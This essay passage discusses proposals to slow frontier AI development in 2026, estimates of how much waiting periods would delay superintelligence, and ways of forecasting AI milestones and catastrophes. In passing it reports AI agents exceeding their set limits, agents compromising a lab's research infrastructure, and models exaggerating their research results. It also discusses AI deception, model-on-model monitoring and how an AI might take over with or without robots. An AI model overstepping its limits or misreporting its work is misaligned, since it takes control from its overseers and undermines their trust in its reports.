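A week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for slower progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

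OpenAI and Anthropic have both since slowed down a little. Agents at more than one company have gone beyond the limits set for them, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one such breach. Anthropic met the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy in November. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

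Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI by only two to three days, based on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The estimate does not cover how much safer the extra work will make the next model, which was Anthropic's reason for waiting.

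Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this as a first step towards legislation and proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so it matters most when progress is fastest. Software efficiency now doubles in about four and a half months. If each doubling needed a new model, a 14-day wait would add about a tenth to that time. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only 16 days, and the same wait would nearly double that.

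The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other estimates in this table are Lifland's, and all of them assume that the wait applies throughout the acceleration:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
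|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays can be longer than the waiting period because each new generation of models has to wait again. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so one does not confirm the other. If they are right, a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months, while Amodei wanted at least a year.

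Lifland and the AI Futures Project think even that would be far too little. They expect that building superintelligence safely would take many years of slower progress, and that no American company or government could slow down that much alone without losing its lead. They want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume research, but no faster than it needed to stay ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's longer plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power among more companies and countries.

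Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. The disagreement is mostly about how long it takes to make AI safe. But by his own figures, an American lead of 6 to 12 months over China would not cover a delay of one to two years, so he too needs either an agreement with China or some way to hold it back. His plan includes talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips.

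Altman and Brockman suggest limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would address the danger directly, but someone would have to measure capability, and the capability indexes that METR used at Anthropic have no natural unit even for today's models.

### What a delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Tuberculosis alone kills more than a million people a year, so if AI could bring a highly effective vaccine, each year of delay might lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The benefits of a long halt to all AI development would have to be large enough to justify deaths on that scale.

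The 2026 measures harm patients much less. Clinical trials take years regardless of which model designed the drug, and doctors and biologists can keep using existing models. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict only the use of a new model to build better ones, so hospitals would not have to wait to use the new model.

A company that slows down alone also risks letting its rivals overtake it. If those rivals are less careful, the delay could make the world less safe. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that a delay can also lead to a sudden jump, because if training stops while research on algorithms continues, the next run will use all the accumulated improvements at once. The paper therefore proposes letting developers continue training a model while testers examine earlier versions, but not letting developers use any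 version for other work until a fixed number of days has passed.

Time helps only if people use it well. In Gan's model, slowing down reduced the risk only when safety research worked, so moving 100 people to alignment may matter more than the six weeks.

### Who controls the brakes

Anyone with the power to slow research can also use it to choose who wins. Chan and colleagues warn that under a badly designed law, a government could slow every company except its favourite. The state would then be helping that company gain the kind of lead the law was supposed to prevent.

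The companies have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei runs Anthropic, the company winning the race, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by trying to lead in both capability and safety, Anthropic encourages others to race in both.

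These objections apply more strongly to a limit on the whole industry, which could protect the leader's position, than to a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, which gives its competitors time to catch up. Suspicion of the motive is therefore a better argument for having someone else set the rules than for having no rules. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies may not be able to set the rules together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

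He wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for favouritism, since an official only has to count the days, but someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Annawang would also let an auditor release one named model early in an emergency, for instance to stop another model that was already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would confirm or cancel each exception.

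## Whether AI's role can be understood before asking when

Governments have to write emergency plans before they know when they will need them. They can plan for AI this way only if they can learn enough about what it would do without knowing the date. Questions about "when" can be about the date, how fast events would move once they began, or the order in which things would arrive. An analysis can leave out the date much more easily than the speed or the order.

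### Describing the event first

In 2021 Karnofsky set out to estimate the year in which someone would develop "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He first described one kind of AI that could do this, PASTA, which does the human work of science, and left the dates for later essays. "Transformative" describes only a result, which many different machines could produce. A forecaster looking for PASTA can list a scientist's tasks, see which of them AI does now and ask how quickly that share is growing.

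Engineers often plan for dangers without knowing when they might occur. NASA looks for ways a mission could fail that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that any of them will happen. Bales (2025) takes the same approach to AI in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A threat model examines one mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales's model is conditional, meaning that he assumes certain facts about the future instead of arguing for them. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. He then explores whether AI could still cause a catastrophe through several harms that make one another worse, such as disinformation and wider access to weapons.

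Such a conclusion does not depend on a forecast of the year, but it applies only if all its assumptions are true at the same time. If three independent assumptions each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 per cent. Bales points out that even a short period in which they all held could be important.

Much of the theory of acceleration is conditional. If AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1, whether AI takes over the research in 2027 or 2047. Researchers can agree on such a mechanism while disagreeing about dates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants converged on a path where AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of projects and finally runs whole research cycles. They discussed an intelligence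 explosion as a natural consequence, but differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be. Their agreement is only modest evidence that the path is right, since people in one field tend to share assumptions.

Conditional questions can also reveal disagreements that are not about dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, generalists skilled at prediction, gave it 8 per cent. For scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent.

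So even with such AI, they thought progress would probably not triple in speed. METR's later estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic makes 18 per cent look low, although it covers only one company. This disagreement is about bottlenecks, so knowing when AI would master month-long projects would not settle it.

### What depends on the moment

Bales's second assumption names no year, but it makes the argument depend on the pace of change by ruling out radical change over weeks or days. The model therefore cannot be used to study the fastest explosions.

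Some results depend on the date because the stock of chips keeps growing. Suppose AI that can replace a researcher arrives either now or two years from now, and needs the same computing power to run in both cases. Leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year, so after two years they would have 9 to 16 times as much and could start with proportionally more AI researchers. If λ is one half, software would begin to improve three to four times as fast as with the earlier start.

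The delay would not change the condition for acceleration or the mechanism behind it, but it would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find, so the initial jump would be smaller.

Defences change too. AI that could break the older encryption still in use today would do much more harm in 2027 than in 2036 if organisations had replaced that encryption by 2035, the final date in NIST's draft plan. The size of the leader's advantage also matters, because a company two years ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model more easily than one three months ahead.

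Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest why it matters which abilities AI gains first. On 7 August the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so it moved work on the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week, though about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to work on other models. OpenAI did not yet have an automated researcher. If its models had become good at research before breaking into computers, the company might have begun automated research with weaker security.

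Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing the order in which AI brings about major changes would guide action at least as well as knowing their dates. Its examples include a sudden intelligence explosion before AI has changed much else, AI transforming the economy first, and AI first improving how people find information and make decisions. If the explosion comes first, people should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. If better decision-making comes first, they can plan for more ambitious cooperation than today's institutions could manage.

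One objection is that superintelligence will arrive before the other changes have time to spread. Forethought doubts this, because large jumps in technology are rare and existing AI seems nearly able to cause important changes. The acceleration METR found makes the objection stronger than it was in 2025. But the order of the changes may also be partly a choice, since governments and donors can pay to speed up the tools they want first.

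### The same AI with and without robots

Suppose that on 1 January an AI system becomes available that can do any research task requiring only a computer. This could happen in a world where robots are about as capable as they were in late 2026, when they could not do most physical tasks, or in one where millions of robots can already do most laboratory and factory work.

A laboratory project used to take 100 days: 50 for thinking, 40 for bench work and 10 for waiting for cells to grow. The new AI makes the thinking almost instant, whether technicians or robots do the bench work. Technicians who work 40 hours a week still need 40 days for the bench work, so the project takes 50 days. Robots that work at the same speed for all 168 hours of the week finish the bench work in 9.5 days, so the project takes about 20.

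| In the first year | AI arrives before capable robots | AI arrives after them |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and mathematics | Can speed up at once | Can speed up at once |
| The laboratory project | 50 days | About 20 days |
| Work in power stations and factories | People do it, with AI directing some of them | Robots do most of it |
| What a group needs to seize power | Many cooperative soldiers and workers | Control of the robots, and far fewer people |
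| What the public has already seen | AI on screens | Years of automated physical work |

Without capable robots, an AI system with harmful goals would depend on people for electricity and repairs, so killing them would soon disable it. If capable robots were already widespread, a dictator or an AI system that controlled them could keep power stations running and patrol cities with little human help.

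Those robots could also make masks and vaccines day and night during a pandemic. Governments would have had years to write rules for the robots and to see automation replace jobs. Neither order is clearly safer. If the AI came first, people would be more likely to be surprised, but they would have more ways to stop it.

The difference between the two worlds might fade within a decade. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* lists three requirements for a radical change in daily life: AI that can do almost anything people can, robots that come close to this in physical work, and better materials and manufacturing. If the AI came first, it could start work on the other two immediately, but building many more factories would take years even with good robots. A catastrophe in the first year could still be permanent, even if the two worlds would otherwise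 have become similar.

By late 2026, AI was more advanced in research than in physical work. But Binder expects that an AI that could do research could also operate robots. If so, the gap might last only as long as it took to build the robots.

### Karnofsky's sketch five years later

Karnofsky thought the systems that automate science might grow out of many commercial products instead of one deliberate project. This resembles what happened in 2026, when groups of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes, AI companies used models to monitor other models, and sales of AI helped pay for the next generation.

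He also warned that developers might know little about how such systems worked inside, and that the systems might try to deceive people. In 2026 AI companies still relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and some models exaggerated their research results. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. He was right to treat the systems' behaviour as part of the problem, though none of this shows that they share a hidden plan.

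Karnofsky put more weight on specialised systems than has been justified so far. He also suggested that an AI with general abilities might learn science from textbooks, as a student does. This was closer to what happened, since general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and control robots. He proposed training AI judges to rate research, but much of the fastest progress came in areas where an ordinary program could check the answer. In his sketch, he did not suggest that mathematics would move so far ahead of medicine.

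He also said the feedback loop did not yet operate because AI could not do everything needed to have new ideas and make better copies of itself. By October 2026, AI was probably already causing much of the acceleration at Anthropic, although people still did essential parts of the research. So AI began to have a large effect on the pace of research well before it could do all of the work.

It is not yet known whether any collection of AI systems can do essentially all the human work of science, or whether laboratory sciences will accelerate as mathematics has. Karnofsky thought someone would more likely than not develop such AI this century, and nothing so far contradicts that estimate.

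A forecast with dates is easier to correct than an undated sketch like Karnofsky's, because readers can check whether it was too fast or too slow. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that its numerical measures had advanced at only about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. By November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the part of the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. So although the scenario was too fast on most of its numbers, it was too slow on the one most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

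### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date may be predicting different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "automated coder". Seven months later, Lifland and colleagues focused on a "superhuman AI researcher". OpenAI has a goal of its own, an "automated AI researcher". The definitions are:

| Milestone | What has to be true | Date |
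|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), in April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI | Likely in 2027, in November 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | AI can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision | OpenAI's goal is March 2028 |

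An automated coder is the easier of the AI Futures Project's two milestones, yet its forecast date is later because of new evidence, mainly METR's report. Lifland and colleagues infer from the report that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. METR's range was wide, so the new date could move a long way again. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down very much.

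The meaning of "superhuman AI researcher" has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used the term for AI that could do the best human AI researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The newer definition compares whole teams. A company might prefer a million ordinary AI researchers to the best human team if the AIs could outperform it by trying more ideas, even though none could match the team's best scientist. Those AIs would meet the newer definition but not the older one.

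OpenAI's milestone allows human supervision, so it looks easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, but its date of March 2028 is later. Comparing the definitions therefore makes the disagreement over timing look larger. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company has reason to set goals it expects to meet.

A century of progress in a decade is even harder to date, because it takes ten years to happen. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could consistently expect the first such decade to end in 2038, or expect it never to happen if laboratories and factories could not keep up.

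*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AI may spread faster than electricity did in factories, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

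Some differences come from wording alone. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the time needed to deploy AI. But both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is better evidence that such answers are unstable than that deployment takes a long time.

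Forecasters can agree on what they are predicting and still disagree about how likely it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's term and has read the same METR report, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. AI solved one in September 2026.

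Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, and choosing in advance which observations should cause a government to revise its plans. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, about halfway to that figure, but "leading" work under supervision is not the same as automating it. Like Anthropic's threshold based on the rate of progress, this kind of trigger does not depend on predicting a date.

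### Whether there is one moment to date

Even a well-defined milestone may not mark the start of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. Ord has defended the decisive view, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more event causes an irreversible collapse.

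Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI systems manipulate public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments expand surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem weakens the institutions needed to deal with the others. A cyberattack on the power grid might then cause a lasting breakdown, even if a healthy society could repair the same damage in a week. Investigators could identify the exact minute of the attack without knowing when society had lost the ability to recover.

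An accumulative catastrophe can happen quickly. Suppose a society needs two years to recover from a serious shock. If shocks arrive every five years, it recovers from each before the next. If progress becomes ten times as fast and shocks arrive every six months, it is usually recovering from four at once. A sudden acceleration could therefore cause this kind of catastrophe within a few years, with no single invention responsible. The society would avoid this if AI also made recovery ten times as fast, but rebuilding trust or retraining workers may be hard to speed up that much.

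The hypothesis is difficult to test because nobody knows where the critical threshold lies, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting one to other work. Societies often recover from combinations of crises that looked overwhelming. Unless a threshold is chosen beforehand, almost any collapse could later be attributed to accumulated crises.

A decisive catastrophe may not have a single date either. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the times when AI gains an ability, affects the physical world, takes over AI research, makes human decisions irrelevant, visibly takes control, and kills everyone. People could lose the power to change the outcome long before an obvious takeover. Mowshowitz thinks they will probably lose it gradually, but still finds the term "point of no return" useful because a plan that starts after that point will fail.

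The two kinds of catastrophe need different warnings. Tests of what AI can do might reveal an approaching decisive event, but they would not reveal that a society was becoming fragile while AI's abilities stayed the same. To detect that, a government would have to measure how quickly society recovers from disruptions, for example by checking whether hospitals took longer to resume normal care after each successive cyberattack.
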